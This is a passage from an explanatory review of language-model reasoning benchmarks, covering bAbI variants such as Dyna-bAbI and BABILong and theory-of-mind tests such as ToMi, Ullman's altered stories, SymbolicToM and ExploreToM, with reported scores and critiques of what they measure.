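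A rule that tracks who saw what could be a shortcut, or it could be the ability that ToMi is meant to test. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, had already considered a similar question about infants and animals. In their terms, a person registers an object at the place where they most recently encountered it. Someone who expects people to act as if objects are where they registered them can pass many false-belief tests without having a concept of belief. Butterfill and Apperly compare this to avoiding poisonous food by its smell, which often works even if one knows nothing about toxins.

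Whether registration counts as theory of mind depends on the definition. Registration is only a relation between a person, an object and a place, so it doesn't count if theory of mind requires understanding that other people have representations of the world. It does count under a weaker definition that only requires attributing some inner state that depends on what people have encountered and affects what they do. Registration is not enough to answer all of ToMi's questions, because it doesn't cover where Anne thinks Sally will look.

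Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about language models to a similar ambiguity. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it arrives at them in the same way. In one of their examples, an engineer programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot then passes the mirror test, which is supposed to show that an animal or a child recognises its own reflection. Le and colleagues' rules pass ToM in much the same way. It is harder to say whether a rule that tracks what each character saw differs from human reasoning, because psychologists still disagree about how people work out what others believe.

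Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, take a stricter view and judge ToMi to be one of four theory-of-mind datasets, out of eight examined, that are prone to shortcuts. They asked a language model to suggest possible shortcuts for each dataset, then turned each suggestion into a program and tested it on further questions. They counted a rule as a plausible shortcut if it scored at least 20 percentage points above the better of random guessing and always giving the most common answer. They also checked whether superficial features of the wording revealed the answers. Their example rules include "last-seen location", and they argue that questions about intentions require reasoning that goes beyond tracking.

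Calling "last-seen location" a shortcut seems too harsh if it means the place where the character in the question last saw the object. Sally's belief in these stories comes from what she saw, so a rule based on what she saw gives the right answer for the right reason. Le and colleagues' rule about the last exit doesn't use what she saw, and it fails as soon as somebody else leaves the room. Either kind of rule can produce a high score on a belief question, so models also have to be tested on stories where the two rules give different answers.

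*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* describes a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that scored 98.5 per cent on ToMi after training on 6,000 of its examples. It scored only 32 per cent on stories in which an object moves through four containers instead of two. These stories contained no new kinds of action, and a reader who kept track of what each character had seen could have used the same method as before. The model had evidently learned something that depended on how ToMi's stories are built.

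A model's method is hard to infer from whether it writes out its reasoning. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that small language models trained without written reasoning often did at least as well on several theory-of-mind datasets as models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The paper suggests that models may be able to solve such datasets without explicitly simulating anyone's mental state. But a network can keep a record in its internal vectors without writing it out, as EntNet does with the locations of people and objects.

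Le and colleagues thought solving ToMi would show some ability to reason about first- and second-order false beliefs, but they called it only a prerequisite for a full theory of mind. Real texts also require a reader to work out what pronouns refer to, deal with ambiguous words and use common sense. Even in simple stories, people can acquire beliefs in ways that ToMi leaves out. For example, its characters never tell each other anything. If Anne phoned Sally to say that she had moved the milk to the pantry, Sally would look there, even though she last saw it in the fridge. The ice-cream van test depends on this kind of message.

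## bAbI stories recombined and lengthened for language models, 2021 to 2026

ToMi's generator combines events at random, so a model cannot rely on a few fixed plots. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) did something similar for twelve of the original bAbI tasks. They trained models on the tasks as published, then tested them on stories that combined the same skills in new ways. Models that correctly answered at least 96 per cent of ordinary bAbI questions scored between 22 and 67 per cent on the harder mixtures.

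### New combinations of old skills

The original bAbI generator has a separate script for each task, so changing the kind of story means rewriting code. Dyna-bAbI replaces the scripts with a settings file. The user chooses the events (moving, picking up, dropping and giving), the language forms (such as pronouns, negation and "either... or"), the kinds of question and the length of the story. Because most randomly generated questions need only one or two supporting facts, the generator can also discard easy ones.

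The twelve tasks, 1 to 3 and 5 to 13, cover only a few of the possible combinations. For example, pronouns appear only in stories where people move around, never in stories where they carry things. If $C_i$ is the set of events, language forms and questions in training task $i$, the new test stories draw on

$$C_{\text{test}} = C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_n, \qquad C_{\text{test}} \neq C_i \text{ for every } i$$

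The model has therefore met every ingredient of the test in training, but not every combination.

The simplest test combines task 2, about carried objects, with task 11, about pronouns. In a story, Daniel might pick up the milk, and "following that he went to the office". The question is then where the milk is. A model could answer if it had learned both skills in a general form. Larger tests combine seven tasks or all twelve.

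Tamari and colleagues compared two networks built for bAbI, EntNet and STM, with three more general ones, BiDAF, RoBERTa and T5. STM had the best bAbI scores at the time. EntNet, STM and BiDAF, a question-answering network, learned only from the bAbI stories. RoBERTa and T5 are pretrained language models, which had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. BiDAF and RoBERTa answer by picking out words from the story, so they could not take the twelve-task test, which includes counting and yes/no questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

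| Tasks | Test stories | EntNet | STM | BiDAF | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Original | 99.0 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Two | New combinations | 72.0 | 67.6 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Seven | Original | 96.8 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Seven | New combinations | 22.2 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| Twelve | Original | 96.2 | 99.3 | – | – | 99.5 |
| Twelve | New combinations | 32.0 | 35.7 | – | – | 67.4 |

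Tamari and colleagues concluded that pretraining helped far more than an architecture designed for this kind of reasoning. The seven-task results support this conclusion, but model size also mattered. A small version of the pretrained model ALBERT scored 57 per cent and the largest scored 80. On the two-task mixture, BiDAF, which had no pretraining, did nearly as well as the pretrained models.

Some failures are easy to trace to the training stories. When Jeff hands Daniel an apple in the park, Daniel must be in the park too. In the original tasks, people give each other things only in tasks 5 and 7, which include no questions about where people are. A network that starts with random weights therefore can't learn from these tasks that giver and receiver are in the same place. T5 could have learned this from ordinary text, but on questions with two supporting facts it scored 12 per cent when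 one of the facts was that someone gave another person an object, compared with 72 per cent overall.

Gifts explain only part of the drop, since they were relevant to 567 of the roughly 3,000 questions in the seven-task test. In the published breakdown, T5 scored about 71 per cent on the other questions.

### More questions or more varied stories

Tamari and colleagues tried two ways of improving the training data. The first kept the original stories and added questions about where people and objects were, including after one person gave an object to another. The second replaced the stories with a much smaller, varied set, whose questions were spread more evenly between those needing few supporting facts and those needing many. Some combinations still appeared only in the test, and the table shows T5's accuracy on them.

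| Training data | Training questions, seven tasks | Accuracy | Training questions, twelve tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 63,000 | 62.7 | 108,000 | 67.4 |
| Original stories, more questions | 190,158 | 71.6 | 368,831 | 72.2 |
| Varied new stories | 17,000 | 95.8 | 24,772 | 84.8 |

Making the training stories more varied helped much more than adding more of them. After training on the varied stories, T5 correctly answered 99 per cent of the one-fact questions in the twelve-task test, 96 per cent of the two-fact questions and 81 per cent of those with three or more facts.

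T5's remaining errors suggest that it had not built a single record of where everyone was. In one story, Jeff drops an apple in the bathroom and Bill later picks it up, so Bill must be in the bathroom. T5 answered "bathroom" when asked "Where is Bill?" but "maybe" when asked "Is Bill in the bathroom?", apparently because another sentence said that he was in either the kitchen or the bathroom. Tamari and colleagues took 446 questions whose answer was "yes" and reworded each as a "where" question. T5 got 79 per cent of the "where" versions right and 48 per cent of the yes/no versions, whereas a program that looked up the answers in a single record of locations would score the same on both.

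T5 did worst on questions that required combining two uncertain statements, getting almost all of them wrong. For example, John is in the bedroom or the kitchen, and Daniel is in the school or the bedroom. John drops a football and Daniel picks it up, so both must be in the bedroom.

The model could handle these patterns, but training on the original tasks hadn't taught it to combine what it had learned. When Tamari and colleagues trained T5 on 500 extra examples of each question type from the new mixtures, it soon passed 90 per cent on both the seven-task and twelve-task tests.

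Models trained on each bAbI skill separately passed the test for each skill but failed on ordinary-looking stories that needed two or three skills at once. This weakens the comparison between the bAbI tasks and the small tests that programmers run on each function. Programmers also test the whole program, because functions that work separately can fail together, and the original bAbI tasks include no equivalent test.

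The mixtures also separated models better than the original tasks did. Tamari and colleagues ranked 20 models by their scores on the seven-task mixture and on SQuAD, a set of human-written questions, and found a correlation of 0.92. For the original tasks, the correlation was between −0.4 and 0.08, partly because nearly every model scored close to 100 per cent, which left little to rank. In *What's my model inside of?*, Tamari (2023) expressed the lesson as a slogan: "The limits of my environments mean the limits of my language (models)".

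### Answering from a prompt

T5 had to be trained on bAbI stories. Later language models can answer from a prompt containing instructions, sometimes a few solved examples, and the story and question. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so the distinctions between strong and weak supervision, and between per-task and joint training, no longer apply. The score now depends on what the model learned in earlier training and how well the prompt explains the task.

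In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Zhun Yang, Adam Ishay and Joohyung Lee tested a version of GPT-3 on all twenty tasks. One prompt gave a few questions with their answers. Another also included the information that led to each answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The table compares some of the results with those of the Query-Reduction Network (QRN), a 2017 model trained on 1,000 questions per task.

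| Task | GPT-3, answers only | GPT-3, chain of thought | QRN, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one supporting fact | 98.4 | 97.3 | 100 |
| 2: two supporting facts | 60.8 | 72.2 | 99.3 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 39.6 | 54.1 | 94.3 |
| 4: relations between two things | 60.4 | 72.7 | 100 |
| 15: deduction | 57.0 | 95.0 | 100 |
| 16: induction | 90.8 | 97.5 | 47.0 |
| 17: positions | 66.0 | 70.8 | 65.6 |
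| 19: path finding | 21.0 | 28.7 | 21.3 |
| 20: motivation | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Mean of all twenty | 80.3 | 86.2 | 90.1 |

GPT-3 did well on induction, where most of the memory networks had failed, but badly at following an object through two or three steps, which those networks had handled easily. Its average of 80 per cent after a handful of examples is still impressive by the standards of 2015, when Weston and colleagues hoped for models that could learn a task from a couple of dozen examples.

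Yang and colleagues then used GPT-3 only to translate sentences into logical facts, such as "Max journeyed to the bathroom" into *go(Max, bathroom)*. A logic program worked out the answers from these facts, using rules the researchers wrote by hand, including the law of inertia. The combined system scored 99.99 per cent, and its answers differed from the answer key on only two questions, both ambiguous.

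The system separates reading from reasoning, much as Lee and colleagues did in 2015, but uses a language model instead of a parser. Its results show that GPT-3 could interpret single bAbI sentences almost perfectly, so most of GPT-3's errors on whole stories probably came from combining the sentences.

### Whether the models had seen the stories before

Copies of the bAbI stories have been on the open web since 2015. The files that RawthiL updated on Hugging Face, for example, contain the stories, questions and answers as plain text. The web pages used to train a language model could include these copies, a problem researchers call contamination, and a high score might then partly reflect memorization.

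Contamination certainly happens with other datasets. Sainz, Campos and colleagues, in *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of several popular benchmarks. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports that language models tend to do better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on newer ones. It also describes asking models to produce examples of a task, because a model that can do so has probably seen some. A model that fails may also have seen examples but be unable to follow the request.

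There seems to be no published test of this kind for bAbI. GPT-3's scores are evidence against wholesale memorisation, since it got 79 per cent of path finding wrong. But it could have learned the form of the stories without memorising any of them. Its perfect score on task 20 is also hard to interpret, because a model could get the fixed pairings of motives and rooms from the web, the prompt or common sense.

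*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) describes generated tests such as bAbI as immune to contamination, because a program can always write new stories. New stories do prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but it can still benefit from practice on similar stories, since the same generator reuses the same few names, places and verbs. Comparing a model's scores on stories with the original names to its scores on stories with new names would be a better check.

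### bAbI sentences hidden in books

Kuratov and colleagues built BABILong, which makes bAbI harder without changing its questions by scattering the sentences of a bAbI story, in order, through text from old books. In one example, "Sandra moved to the kitchen" appears in the middle of a complaint about newspaper headlines. The model has to notice the relevant sentences and remember them to answer a question such as "Where is Mary?"

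The text can be almost any length. Kuratov and colleagues measured it in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes, and published versions of up to 10 million tokens. A text of 128,000 tokens (128K) contains about 89,000 words, the length of a novel. In the 0K version, the model gets the bAbI story with no added text.

The prompt for task 2 includes the rules that an object moves with its carrier and stays behind if dropped. The memory networks had to learn these rules, transitivity and persistence, from examples. Even with the rules in the prompt, many models struggled before any book text was added. At 0K, the median score across the models tested was 99 per cent with one supporting fact, 64 with two and 38 with three, very close to GPT-3's results a year earlier.

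Kuratov and colleagues counted 85 per cent as satisfactory. The next table shows how much text the models could handle at that standard.

| Supporting facts | Without added text | With added text |
|---|---|---|
| One (task 1) | Most models succeeded | Most succeeded up to 4K, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B up to 16K, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and a large Qwen 2.5 model up to 64K |
| Two (task 2) | Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded | None succeeded |
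| Three (task 3) | None succeeded, and the best scored below 80 | None succeeded |

These tasks differ in story length as well as in the number of supporting facts. Stories in task 1 have at most ten sentences, while those in task 3 can have 320, nearly all about the same few people and objects. Some of the difficulty must come from these extra sentences. Supporting facts probably matter too, since T5's accuracy fell as their number rose in Dyna-bAbI, where all the stories were short.

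Kuratov and colleagues report that popular models use only 10 to 20 per cent of the text they can take in. This figure depends on the pass mark and on the maximum length a developer advertises. GPT-4 accepted 128K tokens and was satisfactory on task 1 up to 16K, which gives 12.5 per cent. The same model limited to 32K would have scored 50 per cent on this measure without answering any question better.

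A common way to handle long texts is retrieval, in which a search program picks out the passages most similar to the question and shows the language model only those. GPT-4 with retrieval scored about 60 per cent on task 1 whatever the length of the text, and did worse than guessing on tasks 2 and 3. Suppose Mary gets the milk and then travels to the hallway, and the question is "Where is the milk?" The search finds the first sentence but misses the second, because it does not mention milk. MemN2N had dealt with this problem in 2015 by doing a second lookup based on the result of the first.

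Small models did far better after training on BABILong itself. The Recurrent Memory Transformer reads a text in segments of 512 tokens and carries 16 memory vectors from each segment to the next. Kuratov and colleagues trained a version with 137 million weights on texts of up to 16K tokens. The model remained accurate on task 1 at 10 million tokens, and a related design could process 50 million. They found that the memory stayed almost the same through the book text and changed mainly when a bAbI sentence appeared.

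This shows that the tasks can be solved at great length, but trained models have an advantage over prompted ones. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that bAbI's small vocabulary lets a trained model learn which words distinguish the story from the book. Once the model can filter out the rest of a 10-million-token text, it only has to solve an ordinary bAbI story of a few sentences. Training on one task did not carry over reliably to the others. After training on task 1, Mistral 7B got worse at tasks 2 to 5, while GPT-3.5 improved.

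The models in these experiments are now several generations old. Most BABILong results from 2026 are for small models with experimental kinds of memory, so they do not show how well the leading models would do. Results from *CorpusQA* (2026), which tests models with questions about large collections of documents, suggest that long texts became less of an obstacle. At 128K tokens, GPT-5 scored 82 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 per cent. At a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51 per cent, the best of the three models tested at that length.

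### bAbI in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use bAbI more to study other parts of a model's design or training than to test whether it can reason. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, by Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (October 2025), uses the tasks as training material to study how to teach a language model a narrow skill without damaging its other abilities. Their model, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion weights, scored 54.9 per cent on bAbI before this training.

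They trained one version of the model on the original stories, repeated many times, and another on new stories with up to 100 names or objects instead of the original code's four to six. They also trained both on some ordinary text to preserve their general knowledge. On test stories with unfamiliar names, the version trained on the more varied stories did much better. This agrees with Dyna-bAbI, although here the names varied rather than the combinations of skills.

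Training on bAbI made the model worse at arithmetic. In one problem, James has 40 screws and four tables, each with four legs that need two screws apiece. The original model correctly answered that he would have eight screws left. After training on bAbI, a model did not multiply by the two screws per leg and answered 24. Adding some mathematics to the ordinary text reversed the decline.

Other researchers use BABILong to test new kinds of memory. *STILL* (2026) describes a method that limits Llama 3.1 8B to a store of 256 tokens. On task 1, accuracy fell from 100 per cent without added text to 45 per cent at 1K tokens and 10 per cent at 4K, where the two rival methods scored 3 and 1 per cent. Since most ordinary models can handle 4K tokens on this task, these scores reflect the memory limit rather than Llama's ability to follow a story.

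The external memory in *ASCENT* (2026), with eight slots for storing facts, raised the accuracy of a model with 135 million weights on counting and lists by 97.5 percentage points. The model must have got almost everything wrong without it. A model more than ten times as large gained 90.6 points. Each increase in the number of slots helped both models by exactly the same amount, so the score depended mostly on what the memory held.

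Comparisons between lengths and tasks need some care. *Voltic* (2026), which uses tasks 1 to 3 at up to 2K tokens, points out that the published examples at different lengths do not always contain the same questions, so a difference in scores may not be due to length alone. Task 5 usually needs only one supporting fact, and models score much higher on it than on task 3, although *Dropping the Anchor* (2026) presents tasks 1, 3 and 5 as needing progressively deeper reasoning.

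*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) used BABILong to test a training method for models that compress what they read into a fixed-size memory. Kim and Kothari generated long sequences of events in a text game and asked questions about each event only after at least 4,096 more tokens and 16 more changes to the game world. They tested the models on BABILong tasks 1 to 5 at lengths up to 8K tokens. A model called LaCT scored 21.5 per cent before this training, 25.6 after training on the events alone and 31.1 after training with the delayed questions. For a second model, DeltaNet, the questions added only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

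All these scores are low. In Kuratov and colleagues' data, always giving the most common answer to each task would average about 19 per cent. Kim and Kothari also say they cannot tell how much of the gain came from the delay and how much from practice at answering questions.

They illustrate the skill they want with a key that is moved from a pantry to a bedroom. When asked where the key is after thousands of tokens about other things, the model should answer "bedroom", and "pantry" counts as an error. Neither the game questions nor BABILong covers a character who missed the move and still believes the key is in the pantry.

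## False-belief stories given to language models, 2022 to 2026

Language models can answer from a prompt, so researchers could test them on ToMi without first training them on its stories. In 2022, one of the largest models available answered about 60 per cent of ToMi's belief questions correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. By 2026, leading models with a special prompting method made almost no mistakes on a harder successor to ToMi. Researchers still disagree about what such scores mean, partly because models that answered questions about the usual stories correctly often failed after a small change to the story.

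### GPT-3 on ToMi

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave 1,861 ToMi questions to three sizes of GPT-3. Each prompt included up to 24 solved examples of the same kind of question. The two possible answers were the object's first and last locations, and whichever one GPT-3 assigned the higher probability counted as its answer.

The largest version got 90 to 100 per cent of the memory and reality questions right, but only 55 to 60 per cent of the questions about beliefs. The smaller versions never got above 55 per cent on beliefs, and giving the largest one more than four examples hardly helped. Sap and colleagues doubted that bigger models alone would close the gap.

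GPT-3 tended to name the object's latest location, especially when the prompt had four examples. In one story, James leaves the playroom, Jackson moves some beans from a treasure chest to the pantry, and James then enters the living room. GPT-3 predicted that James would look in the pantry. MemN2N and the Relation Network had made the same mistake after training on ToMi, where most beliefs are true. But the examples in GPT-3's prompts were evenly split between true and false beliefs, so its errors more likely came from a general tendency to favour whatever the text mentioned last. Other researchers had already observed this tendency in language models.

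### Kosinski's stories and Ullman's changes

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children, and concluded that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. The same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 failed when small details of Kosinski's stories were changed.

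One of Kosinski's stories has the plot of the Sally-Anne test. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box while he is out. GPT-3.5 then had to complete a sentence about where John thinks the cat is, and it gave "basket" a probability of 98 per cent. This is one of Ullman's altered versions, retold in full:

*John, Mark and a cat are in a room with a transparent plastic box and a glass chest. John puts the cat in the chest, leaves the room and goes to school. While he is out, Mark lifts the cat from the chest, puts it in the box and leaves for work. John comes home from school and walks into the room. He does not know what went on there in his absence.*

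In Ullman's version with transparent containers, John can see the cat in the box as soon as he walks in, but GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer, "chest", a probability of 94 per cent. It still failed when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room. The ToM stories of 2018 also had transparent containers, but networks could learn the effect of transparency from the training answers, while GPT-3.5 needed to apply the general fact that people can see through glass to John.

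The table gives the probability of the wrong answer for each of Ullman's changes. One sentence to complete was about a belief, and the other was about an action or preference that follows from it, such as where John will look or what Sam, who is delighted to have found a bag, loves eating. In the original bag story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label but cannot see inside.

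| Story | Change | Correct answer | Wrong answer, belief | Wrong answer, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95 | 36 |
| Bag | Sam cannot read | not chocolate | 98 | 78 |
| Bag | A friend has told Sam to ignore the label | popcorn | 97 | 81 |
| Bag | Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | popcorn | 87 | 63 |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | box | 94 | 90 |
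| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them | box | 97 | 74 |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | 97 | 94 |
| Cat | The question is about Mark | box | 99 | 54 |

Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 also failed the action question about the transparent bag, but then found an accidental double space in the prompt. Removing the extra space changed the model's most probable answer from "chocolate" to "popcorn".

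The question about Mark closely resembles the ToMi questions about the second character, which Le and colleagues' rules failed on. Mark moved the cat himself, so he should look in the box. Ullman suggested that the model might have seen so many Sally-Anne stories that it had learned to name the place where the object no longer is. However, in this version both men also return without knowing what happened while they were away, which is a misleading description of Mark, since he moved the cat.

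Ullman argued that a few clear failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly but cannot work out 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

Kosinski had argued from these successes that either language models have theory of mind, or the standard tests do not measure it and psychologists need to reconsider them. Ullman replied that GPT-3.5 had not really passed the tests, and that these would not be the only two options even if a later model did. People judge whether something has a mind partly by what they know about how its behaviour is produced. They can ignore a recorded "have a nice day", though it would be rude to ignore a person who said it. A test can therefore be good evidence about children, who learn from far less text, without being good evidence about language models.

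### Why the altered stories were difficult

A model could fail the transparent-bag story for reasons other than faulty reasoning about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed that story in small steps to find out which inference was missing. They concluded that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

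Whether this counts as a failure of theory of mind depends on which abilities the term covers. Working out what a character observes is an essential part of answering a belief question, and it includes the inference that Pi and colleagues identified. Knowing what "transparent" means is a separate matter, and Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should hesitate to blame a lack of theory of mind when a model or a person fails because they lack this kind of knowledge.

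Ullman's argument also assumed that people would find the changes trivial. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, cite a 2024 experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which people did worse on altered stories too. The models still did significantly worse than the people, so the difficulty of the altered stories explains only part of the models' failures.

Wording may have added to the problem. In a story that Hu and colleagues quote from another test, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should believe him, but the word "confusingly" may lead a reader to expect that somebody in the story will be confused. A written story gives the impression that every detail is there for a reason, whereas a child watching a puppet play can choose what to attend to.

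### SymbolicToM

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* introduces SymbolicToM, a program that tracks characters' beliefs for a language model, so that the model only has to follow simple facts. It keeps a separate graph of the world for each character. In the paper's example, Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob moves the celery to a box. When asked where Bob thinks Alice will look, ChatGPT and GPT-3 both wrongly answered "the box".

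Each graph has nodes for people, objects, containers and rooms, and links such as "the celery is in the basket". There is one graph for the world state and one for each first- or second-order belief. SymbolicToM reads a story one sentence at a time:

1. It finds the links in the world graph that the new sentence contradicts, using an existing model trained to detect contradictions.
2. A language model describes the result of the action ("The celery is in the box"), and other software turns this into a new link.
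3. The program identifies the witnesses, who are all the characters connected to the new link through the graph. Alice has left the room, so she is not connected.
4. It updates the graph of every witness and of every pair of witnesses, then removes the outdated links.

SymbolicToM answers the question about Bob and Alice by selecting the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes. It gives a language model only the story sentences that this graph represents, and changes the question to "Where is the celery?" The Multiple Observer model of 2017 also removed sentences about events that a character had missed, but its designers had to supply the list of witnesses.

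On ToMi, the program raised GPT-3's average score by 38 percentage points, to 92 per cent. The next table gives results for longer stories that contain only the kinds of action found in ToMi.

| Model | Two stories joined | Three active characters | Four containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, trained on ToMi | 51 | 68 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 with SymbolicToM | 100 | 100 | 99 |
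| GPT-4 alone | 58 | 62 | 97 |
| GPT-4 with SymbolicToM | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-3.5 scored near zero because it usually responded that the story did not contain the information needed to answer. The version of GPT-3 trained on ToMi did badly on all three sets, not only on the stories with four containers. Its score on false-belief questions also fell by about 40 points when the researchers reworded ToMi's sentences.

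The high scores with SymbolicToM measure the whole system, not just the language model. The model helped to build the graphs, but hand-written code determined who had witnessed what and whose graph to use. Like the Multiple Observer model, this code cannot represent someone who watches secretly through a window. It also treats everyone in a place as seeing whatever happens there, which is reasonable only for small places such as a kitchen.

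### Faults in ToMi's labels

Arodi and Cheung had reported wrong answers to some of ToMi's second-order questions, as had Sap and colleagues. SymbolicToM's developers also found these errors and published a corrected version of ToMi.

Another fault came from choosing objects and containers at random. In one story, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an apple is in the basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the apple to the pantry. ToMi gives "basket" as the place where Ethan thinks the apple is, because he left before the move. But pantries are usually in or near kitchens, so a reader may reasonably assume that Ethan can see the apple there.

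In a study with 20 people, 20 per cent of the answers to this story matched ToMi's label, compared with 80 per cent when the object was a hat and the new container was a box. In both cases people were reasoning about what Ethan could see, but "pantry" suggested a different room.

Even without a pantry in the story, the reader has to infer that the basket is in the front yard from the fact that Oliver is there when he takes something out of it. The corrected version adds a sentence giving the location of each container, so a wrong answer is better evidence of a mistake about beliefs. Scores on the original ToMi and the corrected version are therefore not strictly comparable.

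### ExploreToM's search for hard stories

In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built ExploreToM, a program that generates stories and searches for ones a particular model will get wrong. Characters can enter and leave rooms, move objects, change them (by salting an apple, for example), and talk in private or in front of others. The program updates the world state and everyone's first- and second-order beliefs after each action, then uses these records to write questions and answers.

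ExploreToM also includes stories in which one character watches an event without the others noticing, or misses it because of a distraction that nobody else is aware of. In either case, the others are wrong about what that character knows.

The program builds stories three actions at a time, using a search method called A*. It gives each unfinished story $s$ a score and continues with the stories that score lowest:

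$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s), \qquad h(s) = \alpha(1 - p)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the share of questions about the story so far that the model answers correctly. The researchers can also ask for features such as three people and two rooms, and $p$ is the share of random continuations that would have those features. With $\alpha$ set to 0.1, the search mostly favors stories about which the model answers questions incorrectly.

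The table gives the percentage of first-order questions that two models got right, for some of the 18 sets of actions.

| Actions, besides entering and leaving | Secret witnesses or distractions | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects between containers | no | 18 | 40 |
| Moving objects between containers | yes | 0 | 25 |
| Moving objects between containers and between rooms | no | 11 | 9 |
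| Private conversations about a topic | no | 75 | 77 |

The first row uses only the actions found in ToMi. Sclar and colleagues emphasise the lowest scores, 0 per cent for Llama and 9 per cent for GPT-4o, but these do not measure how well the models handle ordinary stories. Suppose every story has three questions and a model answers each correctly 75 per cent of the time, with independent errors. On average, it will get all three wrong in one story out of 64, so a search through 50 stories has a better than even chance of finding one on which it scores zero.

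On a random sample of questions from the stories found for GPT-4o, including second-order questions, GPT-4o had a less extreme score of 61 per cent. The stories were also difficult for models other than the one used to find them. Human answers agreed with the answer key on 99 of 100 questions, so errors in the key do not explain the difficulty.

A* search made the stories only slightly harder for Llama. When Sclar and colleagues instead generated random stories with the same computing budget and kept the hardest, Llama scored two points higher on them than on the stories found by A*. The random stories were also longer, by 1.6 actions on average.

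The ExploreToM results suggest that many of the errors were not about conflicting beliefs. Sclar and colleagues separated questions whose answer depends on which character they ask about from questions with the same answer for every character, which can be answered by tracking the world state alone. GPT-4o got 58 per cent of the first kind right and only 37 per cent of the second, and the other two models showed the same pattern. The selection of hard stories may have affected the two kinds differently, but it is clear that these models often failed to track plain facts, which is the skill the original bAbI tasks were designed to test.

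### What models learned from ExploreToM's stories

Sclar and colleagues then trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 79,700 questions from ExploreToM. Its ToMi score rose from 68 to 95 per cent. Here are its results on ToMi and three other tests:

| Test | Kind of material | Before | After | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Sally-Anne stories | 68 | 95 | 84 |
| Hi-ToM | Sally-Anne stories with deeper nesting of beliefs | 30 | 59 | 41 |
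| BigToM | Stories written by a language model | 75 | 81 | 24 |
| FANToM | Long conversations | 0.3 | 0.2 | none |

These gains could come from a better ability to follow beliefs or from practice with the format. One experiment suggests that practice with the format does not fully explain them. The researchers trained five versions of the model on the same number of stories, but varied the share of stories with at least one question that required theory of mind. The model needed a high share to do well on ToMi. All five versions had practised on the same kind of short story, so the model must have learned something from the cases where characters' beliefs differ.

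The trained model may still have learned a narrow skill. ExploreToM includes ToMi's three main actions (entering, leaving and moving an object), and the benefit of training shrank as the tests became less like the training stories. The result on FANToM is hard to interpret because its conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens, while the training texts had at most 300. The model remained accurate on ExploreToM stories with more people and more actions than it had seen in training, so "memorisation" would be too strong a description, but this accuracy is not evidence of a general grasp of other minds.

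A model's written reasoning does not establish whether it infers mental states. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* describes models trained on such tests with reinforcement learning. Those with 7 billion parameters tracked beliefs in writing that a reader could follow, and this helped them on other tests. Models with 3 billion or fewer also became accurate, but their responses became shorter and less meaningful.

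ExploreToM also helps explain why ordinary training might not teach this skill. When Sclar and colleagues generated random stories using only ToMi's actions, at least 78 per cent contained no question on which the characters would disagree. If most real text is like this, a model is rarely wrong to assume that everyone knows the facts. Grant and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2017, when MemN2N did badly on false-belief questions after training only on true-belief examples.

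### How a model finds a character's belief

Another way to separate a model's ability from the effects of a test's format is to examine the computation inside the model. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this with very simple stories in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in it, because he did not see her fill it.

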